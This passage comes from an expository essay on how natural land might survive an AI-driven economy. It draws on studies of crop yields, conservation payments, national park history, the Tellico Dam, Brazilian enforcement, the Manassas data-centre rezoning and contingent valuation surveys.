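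The same seeds can therefore destroy forest where farmers use them and spare it somewhere else. In India, new varieties of wheat and rice suited some districts better than others, so yields rose at different rates for reasons that had little to do with local forests. Foster and Rosenzweig estimate that a 50 percent rise in a village's yields increased the share of its land under cultivation by 32 percent and reduced its forest area by 55 percent. But villages could sell their extra grain to the rest of the country, and comparing villages can't show how much land those sales spared elsewhere.

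World totals capture both effects. Using data from 1961 to 2016, Polasky and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in a country's cereal yields went with about 3 percent less cropland. They conclude that 60 to 80 percent of the gain in yields met extra demand, leaving only 20 to 40 percent to reduce the area farmed. This may overstate the rebound. Their equation already holds crop use per person constant and uses cereal yields as a stand-in for all crops, so imprecise data could also make higher yields look less effective at sparing land than they were. They also cite an estimate that the research behind the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops from the 1960s, kept 18 to 27 million hectares out of farming, which is less than 2 percent of the world's present cropland.

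### Does demand for food level off?

People can eat only so much, but they can use far more crops than they eat. In 2018, higher-income countries used more than 11,500 kilocalories of crops per person per day, about four times what a healthy diet requires. Much of this fed animals, since producing one kilocalorie of beef takes many kilocalories of grain, and some became fuel. The United States turns more than a third of its maize into ethanol. Polasky and colleagues note that governments have usually supported farmers by encouraging new uses for crops instead of paying to retire fields.

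We have little evidence yet that demand for crops stops growing as people get richer. Cropland in high-income countries has shrunk since 1961 because their populations grew slowly and their cereal yields rose a lot, and it would probably have shrunk further if people had not switched to grain-fed meat and biofuels. Across all countries, population had a larger effect on cropland than crop use per person, yields or trade did. As countries get richer, population may level off more than crop use per person does.

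Polasky and colleagues built a model to estimate what this could mean for the rest of the century. For each country, it calculates

cropland = (crop use per person × population × trade ratio) / yield.

The trade ratio is above 1 for countries that export more crops than they import and below 1 for those that import more. The world now has about 1,560 million hectares of cropland, and the table shows how that would change under four scenarios.

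| Scenario | Change in cropland by 2100 (million hectares) |
|---|---|
| Present trends continue | +1,270 |
| Higher-income countries cut crop use to 5,000 kilocalories per person per day | +507 |
| Lower-income countries grow faster | −513 |
| Present trends, but crops grow wherever yields are highest | +211 |

Faster economic growth in poor countries saves the most land, even though it makes people there consume more. Combining it with lower crop use in rich countries would reduce cropland further. If economic growth raised only consumption, the world would need more cropland than under present trends. Slower population growth and higher yields turn that increase into a reduction, and they contribute about equally.

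Both are assumptions of the model. Its present-trends scenario uses the United Nations' middle projection of 10.7 billion people in 2100. The faster-growth scenario uses 6.3 billion, from a projection in which countries quickly meet the UN's development goals, including those for education. It also assumes that yields in countries with incomes below about $8,100 per head at least double between 2018 and 2050, unless local conditions set a lower limit. Five Asian countries, including Bangladesh and Vietnam, more than doubled their cereal yields between 1986 and 2018. But in low-income countries as a group, yields have hardly changed since 1961, and Polasky and colleagues acknowledge that other countries may not repeat the Asian success.

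It is also uncertain how much of this would result from faster income growth alone. Richer countries have higher yields and fewer births, but economists do not know whether higher yields make countries rich, higher incomes raise yields, or both. A country whose income came from a mine or from foreign payments might not get the schools and agricultural research that seem to cause much of the rise in yields and fall in births. Still, the model plausibly explains how economic development could spare a great deal of land without anyone deciding to spare it.

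The model includes crops grown to feed animals but not pasture, which covers about twice as much of the world as crops do. This gap is serious because the families in Mexico spent their extra money on beef and milk. A country could reduce its cropland while its ranchers kept clearing forest.

The trade scenario is the least realistic of the four. It saves more than a billion hectares compared with present trends, but only by moving production to wherever yields are highest, regardless of borders. Farming employs about 60 percent of workers in lower-income countries, and many could lose their livelihoods to imports. These countries would also have to rely on foreign grain in a shortage, when exporters would feed their own people first. Farrokhi and colleagues estimate that removing agricultural tariffs worldwide, a much smaller change, would have only a limited impact.

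### Paying to keep the forest

The remaining cause matters most for things valued for their own sake, but these studies provide the least evidence about it. They do show that money can protect forests when it reaches the people who would otherwise clear them. Costa and colleagues describe a trial in Uganda in which Jayachandran and colleagues offered forest owners in randomly chosen villages yearly payments to conserve their trees. Tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in those villages and by 9.1 percent in the others. In Brazil, a programme called Bolsa Verde paid poor households in forested areas and tied the payments to how much forest the region kept. Wong and colleagues found that it reduced deforestation.

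Unlike those of the Mexican programme, these payments came with an explicit condition about the forest, and that condition seems to matter more than the income. A family that receives money for sending its children to school can spend it on beef from newly cleared land, but a family paid to keep trees standing loses the money if it cuts them down.

Visitors can also pay for nature. Costa and colleagues report a randomized trial in Colombia in which promoting ecotourism reduced deforestation around the sites and created jobs. Linsenmeier used an economic model to estimate that tourism in Brazil had helped preserve as much natural land as the country deforested in the past 20 years. Some of that effect arises because people who work in hotels have less reason to clear land for farms. Visitors also pay for nature's use value, so their money does little for a forest that nobody visits.

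None of these studies measured whether an already rich society kept more natural land after receiving more money. The experiments took place among poor families, for whom a few hundred dollars can change what they eat and how they survive a drought. People on high incomes might respond quite differently, and their wishes would show mainly in how they vote and what they pay to protect.

The four causes also differ in how well they would protect land from uses other than farming. Higher yields and satisfied demand for food reduce the amount of land farmed, but they give nobody a reason to refuse an offer to build on the land that is freed.

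| Cause | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Farmers leave poor land | Labour stays expensive, and farming still needs a lot of it |
| Higher yields meet demand from less land | Lower prices do not lead people to buy much more |
| Demand for food levels off | People stop wanting more crops, including for meat and fuel, and populations stop growing |
| People want nature and act on it | Voters, buyers or donors care enough to outweigh the profit from clearing, and have a way to make their wishes count |

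## Legal protection: case histories and measured effects

Explicit protection should hold even after clearing a forest becomes profitable, but we can't tell whether it does by counting parks. If a government protects only land that nobody wants to use, its parks will look secure until somebody finds a use for the land.

### Did Congress protect only worthless land?

In 1864 Senator John Conness of California introduced a bill to protect Yosemite Valley and assured the Senate that the land was "for all public purposes worthless". The historian Alfred Runte draws on remarks like this one in *National Parks* (1979). He argues that Congress created parks only where it saw no value for logging, mining, grazing or farming, and that the parts it protected could survive only if they stayed worthless for those uses.

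The 1872 debate over Yellowstone fits the thesis well. Congress relied on the geologist Ferdinand Hayden, who reported that the region had frost every month and that its volcanic rocks probably held no useful minerals. Senator Lyman Trumbull told his colleagues that they could repeal the law later "if it is in anybody's way". Unlike the Yosemite act, the Yellowstone act did not promise perpetual protection. According to Runte, Congress made the park so large because it did not know where all the geysers were and wanted to be sure of including them.

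Yosemite is a harder test because some of its land turned out to be useful. In 1890 Congress created a national park of more than 1,500 square miles around the valley, including timber, grassland and mineral claims. In 1905 Congress removed 542 square miles, about a third of the park, and reopened them to industry. It also added 113 square miles in the north, which earlier surveys had shown to be high, rugged and of little economic use.

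The historian Richard Sellars (1983), in an essay also called *National Parks*, objected that Runte had defined both "parks" and "worthless" too narrowly. When the book appeared, only about 13 percent of the places in the national park system were titled national parks. The others included a building on Wall Street and 36 acres of downtown Philadelphia. The scenic parks were valuable too, since railways promoted several of them to sell tickets and hotel rooms, and developers would pay a fortune for house lots in Yosemite Valley. Sellars also thought that Runte had too readily believed park advocates, who had good reason to tell Congress that a park would cost nothing.

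Runte replied that Congress had always meant natural resources. He argued that the country could do without skyscrapers in Central Park, but not without timber, oil and water power. In the preface to the second edition of *National Parks*, he stood by the thesis but noted that ideas of what was worthless had changed over time.

The sales pitch that the parkland was economically worthless was at least partly accurate. Promoters spent years asking Congress for a railway across Yellowstone to reach gold mines near its edge. Congress refused, but it gave up little because the mines never produced much. Runte's thesis therefore explains where Congress first put the big western parks better than it explains whether Congress would defend them. The thesis is also a reason why the parks' survival for a century may be weak evidence about an AI-driven economy, which may find uses for land too high,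 dry or remote for cattle.

### Hetch Hetchy

The Hetch Hetchy valley lay inside the 1890 park, so San Francisco needed federal permission to flood it. The city applied in 1901. Ethan Hitchcock, the Secretary of the Interior, refused in 1903 because a reservoir would defeat the purpose of the park. Sympathy for the city's request grew after the earthquake and fire of 1906 destroyed much of San Francisco. In 1908 a new secretary, James Garfield, granted a permit. Muir and his allies continued to fight it.

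In 1913 a board of army engineers reported that San Francisco could get enough water from several other places, but Hetch Hetchy was about $20 million cheaper. That December Congress passed the Raker Act, by 183 votes to 43 in the House and 43 to 25 in the Senate, giving the city the right to build the dam. The city finished it in 1923, and the water arrived in 1934.

By the engineers' figure, keeping the valley would have cost $20 million, or about 20 cents for each of the 97 million people then living in the United States. Many of them might have paid that much, but nobody asked them, and the law did not require Congress to weigh their wishes against the city's savings.

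The park law delayed the dam by about a decade, moved the decision from the city to Congress, and led the government to find out what the alternatives would cost. But it could not bind a later Congress, which needed only an ordinary majority to make an exception.

Congress became more protective afterwards. In 1921 it took away the federal power commission's authority to license dams in existing national parks. Sellars points out that campaigners later defeated plans for dams at Echo Park, Marble Canyon and the Grand Canyon, although the dams' supporters promised large economic benefits to the surrounding regions. These victories are evidence that Congress does not always give way when protected land becomes useful. However, the 1956 law that spared Echo Park, in a national monument, also authorized a dam that flooded Glen Canyon, which no park protected.

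### The Tellico Dam

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 contained a much stricter rule than the park laws. It required federal agencies to make sure that nothing they built, paid for or permitted would threaten the survival of a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. The rule soon stopped an almost finished dam.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, started building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. It wanted to attract development to the shore of a new lake and to provide some electricity, recreation and flood control. The lake would cover 16,500 acres, much of it good farmland, along with the sites of old Cherokee towns. In 1973 a biologist exploring the river found an unknown three-inch fish, the snail darter. The government listed it as endangered in 1975 and said that it apparently lived only in the stretch of river the dam would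 turn into a lake.

Local people and conservation groups sued. The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably threaten the fish's survival but refused to stop it, because the project was about 80 percent complete and abandoning it would waste some $53 million. An appeals court blocked the dam's completion, and in June 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ban by six votes to three. The majority found that Congress had meant to prevent extinctions "whatever the cost", since it had left out the qualifying phrases used in earlier endangered species laws. Congress had also kept funding the dam after learning about the fish, but the Court held that funding a project does not implicitly repeal another law.

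Congress responded that autumn by allowing a committee of senior officials to exempt a project if at least five of its seven members agreed. They had to find that the project had no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweighed those of any alternative that would save the species, and that it was in the public interest. The Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979) records that on 23 January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico.

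The committee's staff had compared the reservoir with a plan to remove part of the dam and develop the valley around a free-flowing river. The table gives their estimates, from the staff report that accompanies the Department of the Interior's transcript of the meeting (1979).

| | Reservoir | Free-flowing river |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits (million dollars a year) | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Capital and land costs (million dollars a year) | 7.2 | 6.2 |
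| Net benefits (million dollars a year) | −0.7 | −1.1 |

Neither plan was worth its cost, largely because private owners could have earned about $4 million a year from the land. The reservoir was better than the other plan by only $0.4 million a year. The staff had not priced the existence of the snail darter or more than 200 archaeological sites, and even a small value for those would have reversed the ranking. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, said that the dam was 95 percent complete and that even the cost of finishing it exceeded the benefits.

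The dam's supporters then went back to Congress and, in June 1979, added an exemption to a House spending bill when few members were present, according to EBSCO. The Senate voted 53 to 45 in July to remove it, according to *Endangered Species* (1979), a record of votes by the League of Conservation Voters, an advocacy group. In September the Senate reversed itself by 48 votes to 44. The bill exempted the dam from every federal law, not just the Endangered Species Act. President Carter's administration had opposed the exemption, but he signed the bill, the League notes. TVA closed the dam's gates that November.

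Congress overrode the rule at Tellico without much of an economic case, since the government's own economists had found that the dam was a poor investment. The project had determined supporters, including all of Tennessee's members of Congress, while the losses fell on farmers, the Cherokee, and people elsewhere who cared about the river. A rule can therefore fail even when breaking it brings no overall profit, if someone with influence expects to gain.

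The snail darter survived the damming of its river. Biologists moved some of the fish to other rivers and found more in places nobody had searched, and the government removed the species from the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 Ghezelayagh, Near and colleagues concluded that the snail darter was a population of the stargazing darter and had never been a separate species. The campaigners had wanted to save a whole valley, but their legal case rested on the fish. If biologists had reached that conclusion in 1975, the case would have been much weaker, even though the valley's farms and Cherokee sites would have been worth just as much.

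Tellico was also unusual. At the same meeting, the committee exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming on condition that its builders limit their use of water and pay $7.5 million into a trust for whooping crane habitat. Cecil Andrus, who chaired the committee, said agencies had settled more than 5,000 other cases by consultation, without needing an exemption. Much of the act's effect may come from such changes to projects, which rarely become well known.

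The committee still exists, and on 31 March 2026 it exempted oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico. The vote was unanimous and the meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species* (Wyner, 2026), a campaign page of the advocacy group Earthjustice Action. A federal judge then dismissed a lawsuit over the government's earlier analysis of those operations because the exemption had made the case moot, according to *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026). Some House Democrats have introduced a bill to restore the protections. The five-vote threshold was meant to make exemptions difficult, but it does little to prevent them when one president has appointed most of the members and they agree.

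### Why parks look more effective than they are

Famous cases show how rules fail but not how often. To measure that, researchers compare clearing on protected and unprotected land. The simplest comparison is misleading because, as Runte's thesis suggests, much of the protected land would have stayed wild anyway. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, examined protected areas in 147 countries and found that most countries had put them disproportionately on high ground and steep slopes, far from roads and cities. The most strictly protected areas were the most remote.

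Suppose a country has 1,000 hectares of steep forest and 1,000 hectares of flat forest. Without protection, people would clear 5 percent of the steep land and 40 percent of the flat land. The government protects 1,000 hectares, mostly steep, and protection halves the clearing on both kinds of land.

| | Steep forest | Flat forest | All forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area (hectares) | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
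| Share cleared inside | 2.5% | 20% | 6% |
| Unprotected area (hectares) | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Share cleared outside | 5% | 40% | 33% |

Protection saved 6 percent of the protected forest. People cleared 60 of its 1,000 hectares and would have cleared 120 without protection. Comparing the totals suggests that protection saved 27 percent, but the other 21 percentage points come from the slope of the land.

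Matching removes this error by pairing each protected plot with an unprotected plot that is similar in the ways that affect clearing. The estimated effect is

effect = average of (clearing on the matched unprotected plot − clearing on the protected plot),

taken over all protected plots. In the example, steep plots give a difference of 2.5 percentage points and flat plots give 20, and the average, weighted by protected area, is 6. Two-thirds of the forest saved is on the 200 flat hectares, although they make up only a fifth of the protected land.

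Andam, Ferraro and colleagues (2008) applied this method to Costa Rica in *Measuring the effectiveness of protected area networks in reducing deforestation*. They matched plots by suitability for farming and distance from roads, cities and the forest edge. Between 1960 and 1997, protection kept about 10 percent of the protected forest from being cleared. Conventional comparisons overstated the effect by more than 65 percent. Andam and colleagues found almost no sign that people had cleared forest next to the parks instead.

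Matching corrects only for differences that researchers have measured. If park planners knew that a valley had poor soil or a hostile landowner, but the data did not include this, the estimate would still be wrong. Andam and colleagues tested how large such a hidden difference would have to be to overturn their result, and judged the result robust.

In *Global protected area impacts* (2011), Joppa and Pfaff estimated that protection reduced the conversion of natural land in about three-quarters of 147 countries. But when they compared protected land with similar unprotected land, the apparent effect shrank by half or more in about 80 percent of the countries. In *A forest loss report card for the world's protected areas* (2021), Wolf, Levi and colleagues studied more than 18,000 protected areas and estimated that protection lowered the rate of deforestation by 41 percent.

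Protection usually reduces clearing without stopping it completely. We can't tell directly from this what would happen if demand for land rose sharply. Joppa and Pfaff found that protection achieved less on steep land and far from roads and cities, because there was less clearing there to prevent. If cheap robots made remote land profitable, existing parks might prevent much more clearing than they do now, but there would also be much more pressure to allow clearing in them.

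### Enforcement at Brazil's border

Brazil's experience shows the difference between having a law and enforcing it. Since 1996, Brazil has required most landowners in the Amazon forest to leave 80 percent of their land uncleared. In the following years, landowners, along with illegal loggers and ranchers, cleared forest at some of the highest rates on record.

*The Brazilian Amazon's Double Reversal of Deforestation* (Burgess, Costa and Olken, 2019) uses satellite images to compare forest just inside Brazil with forest just across its borders. Soil, rainfall and remoteness change only gradually across a border, so a sudden jump in deforestation there, like the one at Mexico's poverty cutoff, probably reflects the countries' different policies and institutions.

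In 2000, land on the Brazilian side of the border was 37 percent more likely to have lost its forest than land on the other side. From 2001 to 2005, Brazil's annual deforestation rate near the border was more than three times the rate across it. Around that time, the government began using satellite alerts to send out inspectors, issue fines and seize equipment, and it created large new reserves. The difference in annual rates disappeared in 2006. It returned from 2014, during an economic crisis, as the government's commitment to enforcement weakened, and deforestation rose almost to its earlier level.

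The comparison is good at ruling out changes that affected both sides equally, such as a fall in the world price of beef or soya. It can't show which of Brazil's policies caused the difference, because the government introduced several together. Soya traders' 2006 agreement to stop buying from newly cleared land in the Amazon may also have contributed. And the border region is remote, so enforcement might have had a different effect in the busier areas where people cleared most of the forest.

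National figures from Brazil's space agency moved in the same direction. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in the year to July 2004 to about 4,600 in 2012, then rose to about 13,000 in 2021. It fell again after a new government restored enforcement in 2023, to about 5,800 in the year to July 2025.

Brazil's wealth did not rise and fall severalfold over these two decades, and its citizens' love of the forest is unlikely to have changed that quickly. The swings are good evidence both that governments can protect forest on land people want to clear and that the protection lasts only while a government pays for it. AI could make enforcement much cheaper, since software can check satellite images every day, but someone would still have to act on the alerts.

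### Protection that governments take back

Some governments weaken enforcement, while others change the law. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019) counted the times governments had relaxed the rules in a protected area, shrunk it or abolished it. Between 1892 and 2018, 73 countries did so 3,749 times. They removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Spain, and relaxed the rules on another 1.66 million. The removal of land from Yosemite in 1905 is a change of this kind.

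The area that lost protection entirely is small, equal to about 2 percent of the land protected today. But 62 percent of the changes involved industrial extraction or development, which suggests that governments tend to withdraw protection where the land has become useful. Golden Kroner and colleagues found that 78 percent of the changes had come since 2000. Some of that increase must be due to better records and to there being more parks to alter, so it does not show that each park has become less secure.

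Over the same period, governments have promised to protect much more. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, they first agreed to conserve 17 percent of the world's land by 2020, and in 2022 they agreed to conserve 30 percent of land and sea by 2030. The *Protected Planet Report 2024*, from the UN's conservation monitoring centre and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, put coverage at 17.6 percent of land and inland waters. Reaching 30 percent there would mean protecting another area almost the size of Russia.

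Figures for protected area can overstate how much land is safe. Barbier reports that up to a third of protected land is under intense human pressure. Hayward, Griffin and Jones (2024), in *Conservative governments protect more land*, compared 165 countries and found that conservative governments tended to have more protected land but also more threatened species. This is only a correlation, and ideology is hard to score, but it shows that a country can protect a lot of land and still have poor results for wildlife. Hayward and colleagues also found more protected land in stronger democracies, as we would expect if voters' wishes lead to laws.

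A target for the amount of land protected gives governments a reason to choose the cheapest land. A country could reach 30 percent by protecting desert and mountains, where legal protection would change little for now. Protecting more useful land costs more. Barbier cites estimates that setting aside half of the earth for nature would reduce cropland by 15 to 31 percent and pasture by 10 to 45 percent.

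For an AI-driven economy, though, protecting economically worthless land early may be a better idea than present evaluations suggest, because they count only the clearing a park prevents during the study period. A law that prevents nothing for 30 years could matter a great deal later if solar panels or mines become profitable there, and it is easier to pass before anyone has a stake in using the land. The weakness of this plan is that Congress can redraw the boundary, as it did at Yosemite.

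### Data centres beside a battlefield

AI's demand for land has already tested some of these protections. Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia preserves the site of two American Civil War battles that caused nearly 27,000 casualties. Prince William County had zoned the rural area next to the park for farming. In late 2020, landowners there told county leaders that they wanted to sell to data centre developers. The project that followed, the Digital Gateway, would have been the largest data centre complex in the world.

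The land was more historic than wild. Part of the site met the National Park Service's definition of core battlefield, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), but it lay outside the park. Zoning was the main rule keeping the land rural, and a majority of the county's board could change it.

The board had strong financial reasons to change it. Supporters expected $5 billion to $20 billion of investment. The county budgeted for about $65 million in taxes from data centres in 2020 and about $550 million in 2027. In November 2022 the board amended its long-range plan to allow data centres in the area, and the developers QTS and Compass then applied to rezone 1,760 acres for up to 37 buildings.

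The county's planning commission and staff both recommended refusal. The board met on 12 December 2023, heard more than 17 hours of public comment, and approved the rezonings four to three, with one abstention, 27 hours after the meeting began.

The vote did not stand because the county failed to give proper notice of the hearing. State law required the county to advertise it in a newspaper twice, at least six days apart. In *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County v. Oak Valley Homeowners* (2026), Judge Stuart Raphael of the Virginia Court of Appeals explains that the county's clerk sent an advertisement to *The Washington Post* but missed an email and did not confirm the order by the deadline, so the first notice never ran. The county hurriedly placed three others, but the first two were only three days apart. The public also could not read the proposed ordinances until five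 days before the hearing. One board member proposed postponing the hearing until the county had given proper notice, but the board rejected the proposal by five votes to three.

Homeowners and the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation charity, sued. A trial judge cancelled the rezonings in August 2025, and the Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on 31 March 2026. The county and Compass gave up in April. QTS alone appealed to the state's Supreme Court, then withdrew its appeal on 2 July and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

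The courts enforced a rule about newspaper advertisements, which gave the project's opponents time, but they did not decide that the battlefield deserved protection. The county could have advertised properly and voted again. It didn't, because voters had by then removed board members who supported the project. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which backed the lawsuit, told a local magazine that public opposition ultimately stopped the project. She has an interest in saying so, but the new board's unanimous decision to stop defending the rezonings supports her claim.

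The site's legal position is still weak. The courts left the 2022 plan amendment in place, so the county's long-range plan still favours data centres there. The American Battlefield Trust's *Victory at Manassas!* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could apply for a new rezoning. Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals* reports that in September 2026 the board voted unanimously to shrink the zone in which companies can build data centres without special permission. Outside that zone, new data centres will generally need a special permit, but a future board could grant one or change the rule.

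Stopping the project also did not reduce demand for data centres. Northern Virginia and its surroundings already have more than 150 of the largest kind. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, says local opposition and power shortages are pushing new investment towards Texas and the Midwest, where other boards will decide how land is used.

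## Measured preferences: what people pay, vote and give to keep things

Voters in Prince William County removed the board members who had backed data centres beside the battlefield. Their votes showed which outcome they preferred, but not how much they would have given up to get it. That amount is hard to measure when people never visit a place, because they buy no tickets, make no trips and leave no other market evidence of how much they value it.

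Economists therefore ask people directly. In contingent valuation, the method behind the estimated income elasticity of about 0.6, interviewers describe something at risk, a plan to protect it, and the plan's cost to the household. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, argues that people have good reason to answer a yes-or-no question about a tax honestly if they believe that their answers may influence the decision and that they will have to pay if the plan goes ahead. They then do best to vote yes if they think the plan is worth more than the tax, and no otherwise.

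### From Exxon Valdez to Deepwater Horizon

The method became famous after March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The state paid for a survey that Carson helped run, and the researchers estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another estimate put the value of lost recreation in the area at $4 million. If both figures are roughly right, nearly all of the loss fell on people who were not using the area.

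Exxon's settlement also came to about $3 billion, although some $2 billion of that was its spending on response and restoration. The Coast Guard later adopted a version of the prevention plan from the survey, including tugs to escort the tankers. By 2010 those tugs had rescued or taken control of four tankers.

The largest study of this kind followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, when a BP well released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Kiderra (2017), in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*, describes how researchers working for the government interviewed 3,656 randomly chosen adults face to face. The interviewers described the damage and told people to expect another spill within 15 years. They then proposed a prevention plan to drill a relief well alongside each new oil well, so that crews could stop a blowout in days instead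 of months.

Each person voted for or against the plan at a one-time household tax, which the researchers picked at random from five amounts. Some people heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| One-time tax | Voted yes, smaller set of injuries | Voted yes, larger set of injuries |
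|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Someone who votes yes at $65 might have paid much more. The researchers therefore estimated a lower bound, which credits each household only with the highest of the five amounts it would accept:

lower bound = sum over the five taxes of (this tax − the next lower tax) × (share voting yes at this tax).

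For the larger set of injuries, the percentages in the table give 15 × 0.577 + 50 × 0.488 + 70 × 0.380 + 130 × 0.346 + 170 × 0.281, or about $152. The published figure is $153, and multiplying it by 112.6 million households gives the total of $17.2 billion.

The average is high because more than a quarter of people would pay $435. Most would not pay even $65. On these figures, a plan that cost every household $100 would pass a cost-benefit test but lose a national referendum. Whether a preference protects anything can therefore depend on whether the decision is made by adding up what people would pay or by majority vote.

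The $153 also includes some use value, since recreation trips were among the losses. It is only 12 percent more than the $136 for the smaller set, which left out the dolphins and turtles. The difference was statistically significant, but Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) says it looks small. The same commentary suggests the survey's design may have tilted the answer towards what the legal process was likely to produce, since BP's settlement came to $20.8 billion. However, only $8.8 billion of that was for damage to natural resources, about half of the survey's total.

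### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon had meanwhile hired its own researchers to test the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people in Atlanta shopping malls what they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in oil ponds. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds, a second 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

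Economists call this insensitivity to scope. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that it happens because people pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing, and a small good cause provides about as much of it as a large one. Many economists reply that motives are irrelevant if people would really pay, but motives matter to what survives. If people mainly want to feel that they have done their part, the forest is a means to that feeling, and a cheaper cause might provide it just as well.

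Carson has a simpler explanation for the birds. Desvousges and colleagues also told the three groups that the deaths were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cares about whether the species thrives has little reason to distinguish between losses that small. When another economist, Michael Hanemann, repeated the survey with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more to prevent the larger loss.

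Carson (1997) had earlier reanalysed the data in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. Using averages that left out extreme answers, he found that payments rose by about $8 for each additional percent of the population saved. He still conceded that the bird study should probably count as evidence for insensitivity, but he also listed more than 30 tests comparing separate groups in which people offered more for a larger amount of a good. Two of the most careful tests concerned polluted seabed near Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, and in both, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme.

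Paying more for more is a weak test, though. Another Exxon-sponsored study concerned 57 wilderness areas in the American West. People would pay an average of $28.54 to protect one large area with about a tenth of the total acreage, and $78.90 to protect all 57. Carson counts this as clear sensitivity to scope, which it is statistically. But losing one area while 56 remain should hurt less than losing one of the last few, so protecting the first tenth should be worth less than a tenth of the whole. People valued it at more than a third. Unless they valued that area unusually highly, the gap between the two amounts was far too small.

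Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, was much more critical. Besides insensitivity to scope, he objected that people overstate what they would pay when the money is hypothetical, and that they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. He concluded that many respondents have no stable preference to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly". He argued that such surveys should have no weight in public decisions, and that legislatures and experts should do the valuation instead.

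The defenders have decent replies to both further objections. In experiments that compared hypothetical with real payments, the typical overstatement was 35 percent, which is too small to make a worthless forest look valuable. Carson also reports that across 616 comparisons, survey answers were on average 11 percent lower than values researchers inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to fish. But those comparisons concern things people use, so they can't confirm answers about places nobody visits. Actual ballots are a better check, because voters may care about land they never use. In the few cases where researchers surveyed people with nearly the same wording as a ballot measure, the survey predicted the vote well.

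People can reasonably demand much more money to give something up than they would pay to keep it. If nothing else is a good substitute for a forest, a person with a modest income can offer only a modest sum to save it, but might refuse an enormous sum to let it go. More forest will therefore survive where developers need the public's consent than where the public has to outbid the developers, even if people feel the same about the forest in both cases.

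*From Hopeless to Curious* (2013), a reply to Hausman, argues that the debate is still open and that economists should not dismiss the survey method. That seems fair. The surveys are good evidence that many people would give up something to keep places they will never see, though they don't reliably measure the value of each additional hectare.

### Keeping some and keeping a lot

Insensitivity to scope, where people pay little more to protect much more, would greatly affect how much nature survives. Between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, payments rise by about 0.02 percent for each 1 percent increase in the number protected. Between one wilderness area and all 57, they rise by about 0.44 percent for each 1 percent increase.

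Suppose people would together pay W a year to keep an entire forest, and developers would pay R a year for all the land. If payments follow this pattern, people would pay Ws^β to keep a share s of the forest, and keeping it costs Rs in lost rent. For β below 1, the share that leaves the largest surplus is

s = (βW/R)^(1/(1 − β)),

or the whole forest if this is greater than 1. The table assumes that W is $1 million.

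| How payments respond to scale | Forest kept if the rent is $500,000 | Forest kept if the rent is $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (β = 1) | all | none |
| As for the wilderness areas (β = 0.44) | 80% | 1% |
| As for the birds (β = 0.02) | 4% | 0.4% |

People who would pay in proportion to the area of forest saved keep all of it while the rent on the land is below what they would pay, and lose all of it once the rent is higher. People who would pay almost as much for a small area as for a large one, like the shoppers asked about the birds, always keep some forest, because a small remnant gives them nearly everything they want and costs very little. But they give up 96 percent of the forest even when they would pay twice the rent to keep all of it.

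So scope insensitivity gives us reason to expect that an AI-driven economy would keep some wild land, but also to worry that it would keep too little. The calculation may be too pessimistic, since the shoppers in Atlanta knew that most of the birds would be safe anyway. People about to lose nearly all of a forest might care more about how much of it is kept.

### Votes, easements and gifts

Ballot measures involve real money. The Trust for Public Land, a conservation group that helps to draft them, has counted thousands of American measures to fund parks and open space since 1988, and voters approved about three-quarters. In November 2024 almost 60 percent of California's voters approved a $10 billion bond for climate and natural resources, including about $1.2 billion for land conservation and wildlife habitat, or about $30 per Californian. The success rate is high partly because campaigners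 avoid holding votes they expect to lose. Bonds that also pay for water pipes and fire prevention are even weaker evidence of how much voters want wild land.

The economists Matthew Kahn and John Matsusaka studied votes on 16 environmental propositions in California. Support rose with income around average incomes, but at high incomes it fell for some of the measures, possibly because rich people can buy private substitutes such as a large garden or a house by the sea. Support was also weaker where more people worked in construction, farming, forestry or manufacturing. If robots did that work, fewer voters would risk losing their jobs by protecting land, though the robots' owners could still lose profits.

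Some landowners go further and give up the right to develop their own land. They sign a permanent agreement called a conservation easement, usually with a government or a land trust (a charity that protects land), and it binds every later owner. The Land Trust Alliance, the trusts' national association, found that land trusts protected 61 million acres in 2020 through easements, purchases and other means. That is almost 3 percent of the country's land.

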